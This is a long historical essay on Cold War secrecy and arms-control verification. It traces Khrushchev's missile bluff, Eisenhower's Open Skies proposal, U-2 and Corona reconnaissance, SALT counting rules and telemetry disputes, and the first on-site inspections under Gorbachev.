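Secrecy did help Khrushchev hide that he had almost no missiles able to reach the United States. The SS-6 was a poor weapon because it needed a huge amount of support equipment and supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. He sensibly built four launchers and waited for something better. In an open society, the next year's budget would have shown everyone that decision and the shortage of missiles.

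Khrushchev got much less from boasting. While the Americans were at their most worried, he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms. They refused, and the deadline passed without result.

During the bomber scare of 1956, Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and the United States eventually built 744 B-52 bombers. After the first Soviet ICBM test and the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs, according to Bird and Bird. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that year that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning.

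McNamara's explanation understates his own side's responsibility. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen after learning that the missile gap did not exist. The Soviet Union had also openly demonstrated its missile and satellite, which would have alarmed Americans even if Soviet budgets had been public. Soviet secrecy and bluff probably made the buildup larger and faster, but nobody can say by how much. Khrushchev still lost more than he gained, because his bluff lasted about four years and the American missiles stayed for decades.

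Some evidence supports his fear that exposure would be dangerous. In September 1961, as estimates of the Soviet force were falling sharply and the two countries were in a new crisis over Berlin, White House aide Carl Kaysen drafted a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces. The plan looked feasible because there were so few targets. Kennedy did not use it, but it would have given a Soviet general reason to doubt that openness was safe.

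Building missiles quietly worked better for the Soviet Union than boasting about them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 declassified American predictions with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that after the brief period of the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet offensive forces were usually too low. Satellite images showed the missiles already in place, but not how many more Soviet leaders had decided to build. That advantage did not last either. In the mid-1970s critics used the low forecasts to argue that the CIA had been complacent, and Americans began to fear that new Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found from Soviet data that the danger had not been real.

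## Open Skies and reconnaissance from above

At a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders in July 1955, President Eisenhower offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph the whole United States if American aircraft could do the same over the Soviet Union. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) describes two steps. Each country would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments," then let the other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose and take the pictures home to study. The plan did not require either side to give up any weapons.

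American negotiators filled in the details five weeks later (Boulden 1990, *Open Skies*). The blueprints would list the strength, command structure and location of every major unit, along with all military plants and bases. The two sides would exchange similar types of information at the same time. Each would fly its own aircraft as often as it liked, with an official of the host country on board, and observers on the ground would check the lists. The proposal excluded the designs of nuclear weapons.

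The Open Skies idea came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, gathered at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had heard it discussed at an arms control session and passed it on. The panel believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. The panel wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If the Soviet Union failed the test, the United States could start a large military buildup.

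John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, hesitated until the night before the speech. According to Boulden, he backed the offer because it had drama and substance and carried no risk for the United States. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1955) includes a note that Eisenhower's advisers agreed to hide the plan from the British, the French and most of their own delegation.

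History.com's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan* reports that Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would refuse. Records from the month of the proposal suggest that he would have kept his side of the deal if they had accepted. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he describes urging Khrushchev to accept the plan and suggests accepting some Soviet inspection proposals if necessary. A person can sincerely make an offer he expects to be refused, particularly if he would gain more than the other side from its acceptance.

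### What each side would have learned

Soviet officials could get aerial photographs of the United States without a treaty, because shops sold them. *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities*, an FBI paper from 1960, lists their purchases. In October 1953 two officials bought fifteen aerial photographs of Minneapolis and St. Paul. That autumn two others toured Missouri and Texas and obtained aerial maps covering a naval air station, an Army airfield and an Air Force base. A Los Angeles shop took an order for $80 worth. American officials could not do the same in Moscow, where even the hiking maps were false.

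In January 1955, six months before the Geneva summit, the State Department barred Soviet citizens from obtaining aerial photographs, except those published in newspapers, journals, atlases and books. Soviet officials then paid Americans to buy the pictures for them, and one asked for photographs of 45 cities, 19 of them near bomber bases.

The FBI concluded that the Soviet Union was getting the benefits of aerial reconnaissance "just as surely as if planes were sent over this country." It had reason to exaggerate, since the Soviet Union had just shot down an American spy plane and was enjoying the publicity. Some of the FBI's own examples weaken its conclusion. In 1954 a Soviet air attaché offered a photographer $700 to rent a plane and photograph New York City at a scale he specified, and the United States expelled him for it. By 1960 another official was paying for a photographer's flying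 lessons. Soviet officials would have had little reason to take such risks if they could already buy the pictures they needed. Commercial photographs showed what a local business wanted to show, on a date it had chosen, whereas a military planner wants recent pictures of particular runways.

Open Skies would have given both countries the same right to fly over each other's territory, but the United States would have gained much more from it. The Soviet Union already had a fairly good picture of the United States and would have improved it, while the United States would have obtained its first complete picture of the Soviet Union.

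In *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program* (1958), George Whitmore, chief topographic engineer of the US Geological Survey, calculated how quickly an existing jet could photograph the Soviet Union. Flying nine miles up at 750 miles an hour, it could photograph a strip about 13 miles wide and cover some 50,000 square miles of new ground in a day of good weather. The Soviet Union covered about 8.5 million square miles, so one survey would take about 170 aircraft-days. A millimeter of film would represent 94 meters of ground, enough detail to find railways, airfields and construction sites. Aircraft would then return to photograph places of interest from closer up.

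### The Soviet answers

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, at first said that the Open Skies proposal seemed to have real merit and his government would study it. At the buffet that evening Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, summed up the reaction as "100 percent negative." Khrushchev said overflights would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower's memoirs give a harsher phrase, "nothing more than a bald espionage plot against the USSR." Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, that he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov agreed that this was true in wartime.

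Over the next few months Soviet officials raised further objections, which Boulden sets out. The main one was that the plan did not reduce armaments. Foreign Minister Molotov said he might accept aerial photography, but only in the last stage of a disarmament agreement. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower in September that the plan also left out forces and bases in other countries, where much of the American threat to the Soviet Union was. In August he had told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography would not work because both countries were so large that one could "conceal anything." This is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's complaint about espionage, since flights that could find nothing would have been of little use for spying.

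Moscow had put forward its own plan on 10 May, and Bulganin repeated it at Geneva. It would station international observers at ports, railway junctions, major roads and airfields to warn if an army began to gather for an attack. Eisenhower thought this impractical because it needed so many inspectors, and he inferred from Khrushchev's defense of it that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. The Soviets may also have preferred this plan because an observer at a railway junction would not learn where their bombers were or how few they had.

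Eisenhower told Khrushchev at Geneva that he was willing to accept both ground inspection and surveillance flights. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out." A year later Eisenhower reminded Bulganin by letter that he had agreed to ground inspection on the assumption that Moscow would accept the flights.

The Soviet refusal of Open Skies in 1955 was reasonable, because the Soviet Union was the weaker side and a map of its airfields would have helped an attacker. Overflights would also have exposed the trick that made its bomber force look larger at that year's Aviation Day display. Soviet leaders did not know that the Quantico panel had planned an American buildup if they refused, but the buildup would have been less dangerous than a surprise attack guided by good photographs.

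The Soviet refusals of 1957 and 1958 are harder to defend. In April 1957 Moscow offered to open about 7.1 million square kilometers of its territory in exchange for a nearly equal area of the United States, Alaska and everything west of the Mississippi. The Soviet zone covered about a third of the Soviet Union, mostly in Siberia, while the American zone covered about three-quarters of the United States. In August the Western powers offered several alternatives, including an Arctic-only zone if the Soviet Union also accepted one in Europe. Moscow dismissed the Arctic as too barren to be worth inspecting, but the following spring it complained to the UN Security Council that American bombers were flying toward the Soviet Union across the Arctic. The United States responded by proposing an Arctic inspection zone, which ten of the Council's eleven members voted for and the Soviet Union vetoed.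 By then Soviet leaders also knew that American aircraft were photographing their country without permission.

### The U-2 and Corona

In November 1954, eight months before Geneva, Eisenhower approved money for thirty high-altitude spy planes, later known as the U-2. Boulden finds no evidence that Eisenhower proposed Open Skies to make their flights legal. According to *Ike and his Spies in the Sky* (Haight, 2009), the United States was already trying cruder methods. Military aircraft crossed into Soviet territory from 1954 to 1956, and the Air Force released balloons carrying cameras, which produced more Soviet protests than useful intelligence.

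The first U-2 flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its designers hoped it would fly too high for Soviet radar to follow, but the radar detected it from the start. Soviet fighters could not reach it, and the government complained in private because a public complaint would have revealed this weakness. Over nearly four years the United States sent about two dozen U-2 flights across the Soviet Union. They photographed about 1.3 million square miles, or 15 percent of the country, so the Air Force could still argue that the missiles were in the areas not yet photographed.

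Eisenhower decided on each flight himself and disliked doing so. In February 1960 he told his intelligence advisers that his one asset at a summit was his reputation for honesty, and that losing a plane during serious negotiations could ruin it. In April he allowed one more flight, as long as it took place by 1 May. That day, a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers's plane near Sverdlovsk. American officials said that a weather plane had strayed off course, but Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. The summit planned for that month in Paris collapsed.

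Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, justified the flights by pointing out that the Soviet Union kept its borders closed and had rejected Open Skies. Soviet Weekly (1960), a Soviet newspaper for British readers, replied that Herter considered it unacceptable for the Pentagon not to have access to Soviet defense secrets. This was a fair description, since Herter was claiming that a closed society's secrecy gave others a right to break into it, a rule no government would accept for its own secrets.

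In August 1960, three and a half months after the shootdown, an American satellite returned film of about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together had photographed. Eisenhower had approved the program, code-named Corona, in 1958, and officials disguised it as a series of scientific satellites called Discoverer. If a reporter asked whether Discoverer was for reconnaissance, the prepared answer was "No." Whitmore had illustrated the difficulty of satellite photography that year by imagining a 200-inch telescope in orbit, which would have produced pictures at about the same scale as a camera on a jet nine miles up. Corona used a much smaller camera and dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule. The program had a dozen failures before the August success. Its first camera could make out objects about 40 feet across, and later ones could make out objects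 of about 6 feet. By the time it ended in 1972, Corona had taken more than 800,000 photographs.

### Why satellites were easier to accept

International law gives every state control of the air above it, so the U-2 flights were plainly illegal, but nobody had settled how high that control extended. A panel of advisers that Eisenhower appointed in 1954 had recommended satellites partly because they might establish a right to operate in space. The Soviet Union largely set that precedent itself in October 1957, when Sputnik crossed dozens of countries without their permission. Several senior American officers disliked the precedent, but Eisenhower chose not to contest it because, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the United States had more to gain than to lose from mutual transparency with a closed society.

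Moscow at first objected to spy satellites, and in 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare that gathering intelligence from space was incompatible with peaceful uses of space. It dropped the demand in 1963. By then it had its own photographic satellites, which it wanted for watching American forces and, increasingly, China. It also lacked a reliable way to shoot satellites down.

An agreement on aircraft would have required the Soviet government to agree publicly, admit foreign crews and explain the decision to its own officers, while it could accept satellites by saying nothing. American secrecy made this easier, because the US government did not publicize Corona's photographs and so never forced Khrushchev to respond to them. Tacit acceptance also left each side free to hide things. Satellites followed predictable schedules, so a Soviet commander could put a sensitive aircraft under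 a roof before a satellite passed over, whereas Open Skies aircraft could have returned as often as their owners liked.

Reconnaissance satellites did not benefit the United States and the Soviet Union equally. The Soviet Union could already learn much from American publications, while the United States needed satellites to make up for the lack of Soviet publications. The Soviet Union had called aerial reconnaissance espionage but tolerated the same imbalance in space, probably because it could not stop the satellites and its growing missile force made exposure less dangerous. The two countries first protected satellites by treaty in 1972.

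### The 1992 treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in May 1989, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness and partly to look less passive on arms control. By then both superpowers had excellent satellites, but smaller countries did not. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, argued that these countries needed their own evidence if Europe was to reduce its armies.

At the first negotiations, in Ottawa in February 1990, the Soviet Union wanted a common fleet of aircraft and a common center for processing the pictures, and insisted that only Soviet aircraft fly over Soviet territory. NATO wanted each country to use its own planes. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, was a compromise. A visiting team could bring its own aircraft unless the host insisted on supplying one, and every party could obtain the pictures from any flight. The treaty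 did not come into force until 2002.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each country accepted a yearly quota of flights based loosely on its size and could fly no more missions than it accepted, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States had a ceiling of 42, Russia and Belarus shared another 42, and Portugal had 2. The treaty allowed still and video cameras, radar that worked at night and through cloud, and infrared scanners. It limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck. All parties had to approve each sensor, and host officials rode along to check that the crew used the sensors as agreed.

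A country received 72 hours' notice of an inspection flight. *Open Skies*, a 1996 guide from the Federation of American Scientists, advised American companies testing secret equipment outdoors to use that time to cover it or move it inside. The notice reduced what the flights could discover, but it made them acceptable to governments that had refused unlimited flights.

Some American officers came to think that Russia was benefiting more from the treaty than the United States was. In 2016 Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, called the treaty a critical part of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the flights gave Russia a significant advantage in studying American bases, ports and infrastructure. Russia had fitted its aircraft with digital cameras, while the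 Americans were still using film.

The Stimson Center replied that other members had agreed to let the United States use digital cameras too, and that the Pentagon had been slow to buy them. Officials ordered the upgrade in 2012 but did not ask companies for bids until 2015, although it would have cost perhaps $45 million. By then anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimeters, finer than the treaty allowed. The United States also flew over Russia twice as often in 2015 as Russia flew over the United States.

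The number of flights is weak evidence of who gained more, because American satellites already showed Washington most of what its Open Skies planes could see. Russia had fewer good satellites, so each of its flights may have added more. But most of the added pictures showed places that commercial satellites also photographed. The clearest gains probably went to countries with no spy satellites, such as Ukraine, whose officers joined an American flight over Russia in 2015. These countries could show Open Skies pictures to their public and allies, which American intelligence agencies would seldom let them do with secret pictures.

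The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. The administration complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometers, kept observers away from part of its border with Georgia, and refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019. It also accused Russia of using pictures from the flights to choose missile targets. Russia denied breaking the treaty and complained of American limits on flights over Alaska and Hawaii. The violations seem to have been real, but leaving did not restore access to Kaliningrad, and many European members had asked the United States to stay.

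After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer photograph American territory, while US allies could still photograph Russia. Moscow asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their pictures to Washington and would keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. It said their answers were inadequate and left in December 2021. In 1955, Bulganin had raised the same problem of American bases abroad.

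## SALT: verification by satellite and Soviet forces counted in American figures

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the SALT negotiations in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Both countries could by then photograph each other's missile fields from orbit, so each could check a limit on the other's forces without sending anyone across the border. A Soviet participant interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, recalled that the delegations spent the first meetings getting used to each other and bargained hard throughout. In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. A second round led to the SALT II treaty in June 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments largely kept to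 it for several years.

For most of the 1970s, the Soviet delegation would not say how many missiles its country had, so the Americans supplied the figures for both sides, taking the Soviet ones from their own intelligence.

### American numbers and American names

William Van Cleave, a Defense Department official who had advised the American delegation, told senators in July 1972 that the Soviet delegation avoided details in the first round, "particularly when it came to numbers" (Senate Committee on Government Operations, *International Negotiation*, 1973). The Americans brought packages of specific limits, and the Soviets answered with general principles. After the United States presented a detailed proposal in the summer of 1970, the Soviets agreed to small technical meetings, but they mostly asked questions and the Americans answered them. Van Cleave thought private conversations between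 delegates were even riskier, because an American might reveal a fallback position before Washington had settled on it.

Van Cleave opposed the 1972 agreements, and Henry Jackson, the senator questioning him, was one of their leading critics. But a Soviet witness suggests one reason why Soviet diplomats had so little to say about details. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the talks, told former American officials at a 1994 conference that for most of the period the Soviet military did not know him personally and "did not know how to talk with me," according to the transcript at the National Security Archive. He said diplomats were always eager to learn what their own side was doing but found it very difficult. Elsewhere in the transcript he admitted to exaggerating, but insisted that Soviet diplomats had found it very hard to negotiate constructively.

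*Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) recounts the best-known story about Soviet secrecy at SALT. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, got confused about whether the American Minuteman missile or the much larger Soviet SS-9 was bigger. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior military officer, broke protocol to correct him. Ogarkov then urged a senior American to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since such things "need not concern our civilian colleagues."

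This is an anecdote. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, was not at the talks, and the American in the story is unnamed. Dobrynin's recollections make it believable, because the military also confided little in him, a civilian at least as senior as Semenov. If Ogarkov did say it, he was hiding Soviet weapons from Soviet officials, as the designers and factory managers in Harrison's archives did. He could hardly have hidden them from the Americans, who were describing them.

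The Americans had their own designations for Soviet missiles, such as SS-9. The Soviet Union later supplied names for use in treaties, such as RS-18 for the missile Americans called the SS-19, but its rocket forces had other names. The text of SALT II also calls the Soviet heavy bombers by their designers' names, Tupolev and Myasishchev, instead of the Western nicknames Bear and Bison.

The Americans supplied the figures, but the Soviet delegation, which offered none, could still dispute which weapons belonged in the count. Van Cleave complained that his fellow Americans had adopted the Soviet phrase "forward based systems" for American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. Moscow wanted to count these as strategic weapons while leaving out its own forces of similar range.

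American newspapers also helped the Soviet side. The United States presented its new proposal on 24 July 1970, and the next day *The New York Times* guessed that it would cap each side at 1,900 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Moscow had just heard the proposal in the negotiations, so this report added nothing. Later reports were more useful because they followed changes in the American position on missile defense. According to the press, the United States asked to defend four missile fields, then three, and then might settle for two, which would have given Soviet negotiators who read the reports good reason to wait for a better offer.

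### What the 1972 agreements protected

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three rules, and Article XV of SALT II repeats them. The rules are quoted here from SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side would check the other with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal," in a manner consistent with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification."

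The first two rules gave legal protection to satellites that each government had previously only tolerated. The reference to international law meant that this protection covered satellites but not another U-2 flight. The third rule applied on the ground, so a commander could no longer cover new missile silos to hide them from satellites.

The rules did not require either side to supply information or allow site visits. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would hear complaints, but governments gave it information only "on a voluntary basis." The ban on concealment did not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue. An accuser also had to show that concealment was deliberate, which is difficult to do from a photograph.

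The Interim Agreement did not state how many land-based launchers the Soviet Union had. Each side promised not to start building more after 1 July 1972. Van Cleave put the Soviet total at something over 1,600 "by our calculations," and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gave it as about 1,618, against 1,054 American launchers. A freeze could work without an agreed total because satellites could reveal new silo construction even if the count of existing silos was wrong.

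### Limits written for a camera

In 1973 American intelligence found about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields along the Trans-Siberian Railway. They were cylindrical, with blow-away doors and the kind of suspension used for launchers, and they looked like a flagrant violation. Soviet officials replied that they were hardened control centers for launching other missiles. The United States raised the matter again in 1975 and 1976 but dropped it in early 1977, after concluding that the Soviets were using the silos as control centers. The Heritage Foundation, which generally distrusted Soviet motives, agreed that Moscow was unlikely to have risked installing 150 illegal missiles knowing that the Americans would see them. Satellites found the silos within about a year of the freeze, but Washington needed several more years, and Soviet explanations, to settle what they were for.

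On another occasion the Soviets reported their own breach. The 1972 agreement allowed them up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but they had to dismantle an old launcher for each new one beyond 740. In 1976 they told the Standing Consultative Commission, before the Americans could complain, that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed not to start sea trials of any more missile submarines until they had finished. They had little to gain by keeping quiet, since the old launchers were visible from orbit.

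Negotiators limited launchers because they could count them. A missile can be stored in a warehouse, but silos are fixed and submarines have to go to sea. SALT II did not limit the number of missiles a country could make. To prevent a silo from firing several missiles in succession, it banned storing spare missiles at launch sites and developing systems for rapid reloading. It counted a new submarine's launchers once sea trials began, because by then the submarine had left its building hall.

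Warheads were much harder to count. In the late 1960s both countries were developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets, and satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. One American participant told WGBH that a ban on flight tests would have been the "real handle" on the problem, since a country would be reluctant to rely on MIRVs it had never tested. The Americans had tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not, so the ban would have frozen an American lead, but he said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted it. This is hearsay, and he conceded that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought otherwise.

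The United States never properly tested whether the Soviet Union would accept a MIRV ban, because its offer required on-site inspection, which the Soviets had been refusing for years. Van Cleave suspected that the United States had made the offer mainly to show Congress and the public that it had tried, since it dropped the idea so quickly.

By 1979 both countries had MIRVs, and SALT II counted them by type. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher built for that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was inside it. At the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk missile fields in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had put missiles with and without MIRVs into silos that looked alike, and the two sides agreed to count them all as MIRV launchers. The Soviet Union therefore used up part of its MIRV quota on missiles with single warheads, because it had no accepted way of proving what they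 were.

The worst quarrel over definitions was about missile size. The Interim Agreement barred converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans announced that they would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest light missile then in service. The Soviets never accepted this definition. By 1975 they were replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic meters, with the SS-19, which had about 100. The State Department acknowledged in 1978 that this went against the American statement but did not violate the agreement.

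The agreement that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent also left room for argument. A cylinder's volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, so a silo made 15 percent deeper gains 15 percent in volume, one made 15 percent wider gains about 32 percent (1.15²), and one made both deeper and wider by 15 percent gains about 52 percent (1.15³). American negotiators said they had meant an increase in only one dimension, but critics noticed that the wording could allow the largest figure. SALT II instead limited the increase in volume to 32 percent.

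### The SALT II data base

In SALT II the Soviet Union finally gave its own figures in writing. On 18 June 1979 the heads of the two delegations signed a memorandum, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), agreeing that the following forces had existed on 1 November 1978. The last row is the total of the three main categories.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
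| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 576 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The total mattered because SALT II set an initial ceiling of 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. On these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to get rid of 254 launchers or bombers to meet the lower ceiling, and the United States 34.

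On the day of signing, each side also handed over a separate declaration of its current forces. The Soviet Union reported 608 MIRV launchers on land and 144 at sea, an increase of 32 and 16 in under eight months. The United States reported one fewer bomber and three bombers newly equipped for long-range cruise missiles. The treaty required both governments to keep the figures current and to notify each other at least twice a year of the weapons they had dismantled.

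American intelligence probably learned little from the totals. The United States signed the Soviet numbers as agreed fact, which it would hardly have done if its satellites had shown something very different. The totals also fit the earlier rules. The Soviet ICBM total was about 220 below the 1972 estimate, while the submarine total was 210 above the level at which each new launcher had to replace an old one. But the Soviet government was now answerable for a specific claim. Before 1979 a wrong count had been an American mistake, but now a silo missing from the Soviet declaration would be evidence of cheating.

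According to American accounts of the talks, Semenov responded to the decision to share data by telling his counterpart that the Americans had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The line is often retold as a remark about ending four hundred years of Russian secrecy, which is a reasonable paraphrase but changes the wording. The story seems to come from American recollections, and nothing like it appears in the memorandum or the declarations, so it is best treated as an anecdote, like the Ogarkov story.

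The data base left out the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that Americans feared could reach the United States, though Moscow denied that it was meant to. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the bomber and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered this commitment essential to the treaty. Satellites could count Backfires parked at an airfield, but yearly production was much harder to check from above, and the Soviet Union offered only its assurance that it would keep to the limit.

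### The dispute over telemetry

During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements such as acceleration and fuel use by radio to engineers on the ground. Anyone with a suitable antenna in the right place can record these signals, called telemetry. American analysts used Soviet telemetry to work out how much a missile weighed and how much it could carry.

Information that photographs could not supply became more important with each agreement. Analysts could check the 1972 launcher limits mostly with photographs. SALT II also allowed each side only one new type of ICBM. It defined a heavy missile by its launch weight and its throw-weight (the weight it can send toward a target), neither of which is visible in a photograph of a closed silo.

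In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from tests of the SS-20, a mobile missile. Critics called this deliberate concealment and therefore a breach of the Interim Agreement. The Heritage Foundation reported that American analysts later decoded the signals and concluded that the SS-20 had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If the Soviets replaced the ballast with fuel, the missile might be able to reach the United States.

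The charge of a violation was weak, however. The Interim Agreement did not limit missiles of the SS-20's declared range or ban mobile ICBMs. The United States had only stated that it would regard mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. Encryption that hid a weapon outside the agreement did not obviously prevent anyone from checking compliance with it. Still, the case showed that a test could easily mislead even an observer who could read the signals.

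Telemetry was among the last issues holding up SALT II. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, wanted a complete ban on encryption. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he calls the compromise his side accepted in December 1978 a "Catch 22." The Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but they would not let those provisions cover everything the Americans wanted to know. Rowny called the offer meaningless. He later resigned and campaigned against the treaty, so he had reason to describe the compromise unfavorably.

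The final text of the treaty let each side encrypt telemetry as long as this did not impede verification. The rule was flawed because the Americans could not show that a channel carried relevant data if they could not read it. They could have told the Soviets which measurements they needed, but this would have revealed which signals they could intercept and how they used them. The transparency-security tradeoff usually burdens the country under inspection, but here it burdened the inspectors as well.

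The Soviet Union had a reason to encrypt telemetry beyond hiding violations. Telemetry also reveals a missile's accuracy and reliability, which SALT II did not limit, and broadcasting all of it unencrypted would help a rival plan a war. The Americans also had reason to worry, because they had lost listening posts near the Soviet test range in the Iranian revolution only months before the signing. The dispute continued after the talks, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the encryption rule.

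### Did the American figures favor either side?

Van Cleave's strongest complaint was that the United States entered SALT ahead of the Soviet Union and came out behind. In late 1969 the United States had about 1,700 missile launchers on land and at sea, and the Soviet Union had 1,200 or 1,300. By May 1971 the Soviet Union had around 2,000. Jackson said the final agreement gave the United States a 50 percent disadvantage in the number of missiles.

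This does not show that the lack of Soviet data hurt the Americans. The Soviet Union caught up by digging silos and launching submarines, which the United States counted by satellite. Analysts had failed to predict how far the buildup would go, but a Soviet statement of current numbers would not have helped them do so. Jackson's comparison also left out bombers and MIRVs, where the United States led. Van Cleave himself blamed American impatience. The president had twice publicly promised an agreement by a certain time, and his negotiators made new offers before the Soviets had answered the old ones.

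The American delegation also had less experience than the Soviet one, which kept its members. Rowny recalled, in another passage published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, that the other American agencies changed their representatives every year or two and that only he stayed from beginning to end. Better information about Soviet forces could not have fixed this disadvantage.

The Soviet military gained something by letting the Americans give their figures first. Ogarkov could learn from each figure how much the satellites had found, then correct it or stay silent. But silence was useful only if the American count was too low, and for silos and submarines it evidently was not. Soviet diplomats had to bargain over weapons that their own military told them little about. Dobrynin recalled instructions from Moscow to tell the Americans the Soviet position without compromising, which left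 him little use for what he learned from them.

The American figures were therefore good enough for anything a camera could count, and they gave neither side much of an advantage there. The United States was worse off in learning what was inside a missile. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the country knew little about Soviet warhead designs, which satellite photographs could not show. At Vienna in 1979 Carter and Brezhnev agreed that further reductions would rely on national technical means and, "as appropriate, cooperative measures" to make those means work better.

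## Glasnost and the first intrusive inspections

In 1979 the Soviet Union gave the United States a page of totals for its missiles and bombers. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and began to loosen censorship under the slogan of glasnost, or openness. By the end of August 1988, American teams had visited 129 Soviet missile sites and counted what was there.

The Soviet Union may have let inspectors in because it was becoming an open society. But the same few people controlled censorship and the missile bases, and they may simply have decided to loosen one and open the other. If the first explanation is right, intrusive inspection of a closed state has to wait until the state changes at home. If the second is right, it only requires leaders who see some benefit in it.

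| Date | Opening to foreigners | Opening at home |
|---|---|---|
| July 1986 | American scientists start installing instruments near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site | |
| September 1986 | Moscow accepts inspection of military exercises | |
| December 1986 | | Gorbachev lets the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from exile |
| December 1987 | Gorbachev signs the INF Treaty, with inspection of missile bases | |
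| March 1989 | | Voters choose between rival candidates for a new legislature |
| October 1989 | The foreign minister admits that a Soviet radar broke a treaty | |
| June 1990 | | A new law abolishes press censorship |
| July 1991 | Gorbachev signs START I | |

Soviet newspapers were already bolder in 1986, largely because the party encouraged them to criticize officials who resisted reform. But censorship was still in force, and the legislature still approved whatever the party proposed. Nobody outside the leadership could make the government admit foreign inspectors.

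### Exercises and test sites

In September 1986, 35 states from Europe and North America agreed in Stockholm to give 42 days' notice of any military exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse and had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The United States first used this right at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

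The Stimson Center presents the admission of foreign observers as an early sign that Gorbachev was serious about openness, although it misdates the decision to 1983, before he was in power. Inspection by such observers was also the easiest kind for Moscow to accept, because the Stockholm inspectors had much the same job as the ground observers Moscow had proposed in 1955.

Nuclear testing was more sensitive. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1985, and President Reagan had refused to join him, citing doubts about verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1986). The council wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban.

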